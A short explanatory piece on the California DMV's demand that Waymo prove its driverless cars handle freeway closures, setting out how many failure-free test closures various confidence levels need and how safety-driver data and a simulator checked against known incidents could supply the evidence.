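The California DMV wants Waymo to prove that its driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards, but has set no date for a decision. To show with 95% confidence that the cars handle at least 99% of freeway closures correctly, Waymo would need to test them on 299 closures without a failure. Showing 99.9% would take about 3,000. The test closures would have to differ from one another and be typical of those the cars will meet. Even at 99.9%, a fleet that encountered 1,000 closures a day would enter an average of one a day.

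Waymo can collect some of this evidence with specialists at the wheel, provided it counts as a failure every case where they had to keep the car out of a closed lane. Simulation can add rarer layouts, but Waymo should first run the old software through simulated copies of the 24 known incidents. If the simulated cars stay out of the lanes that the real ones entered, the new software's success in the same simulator would be weak evidence for reopening.
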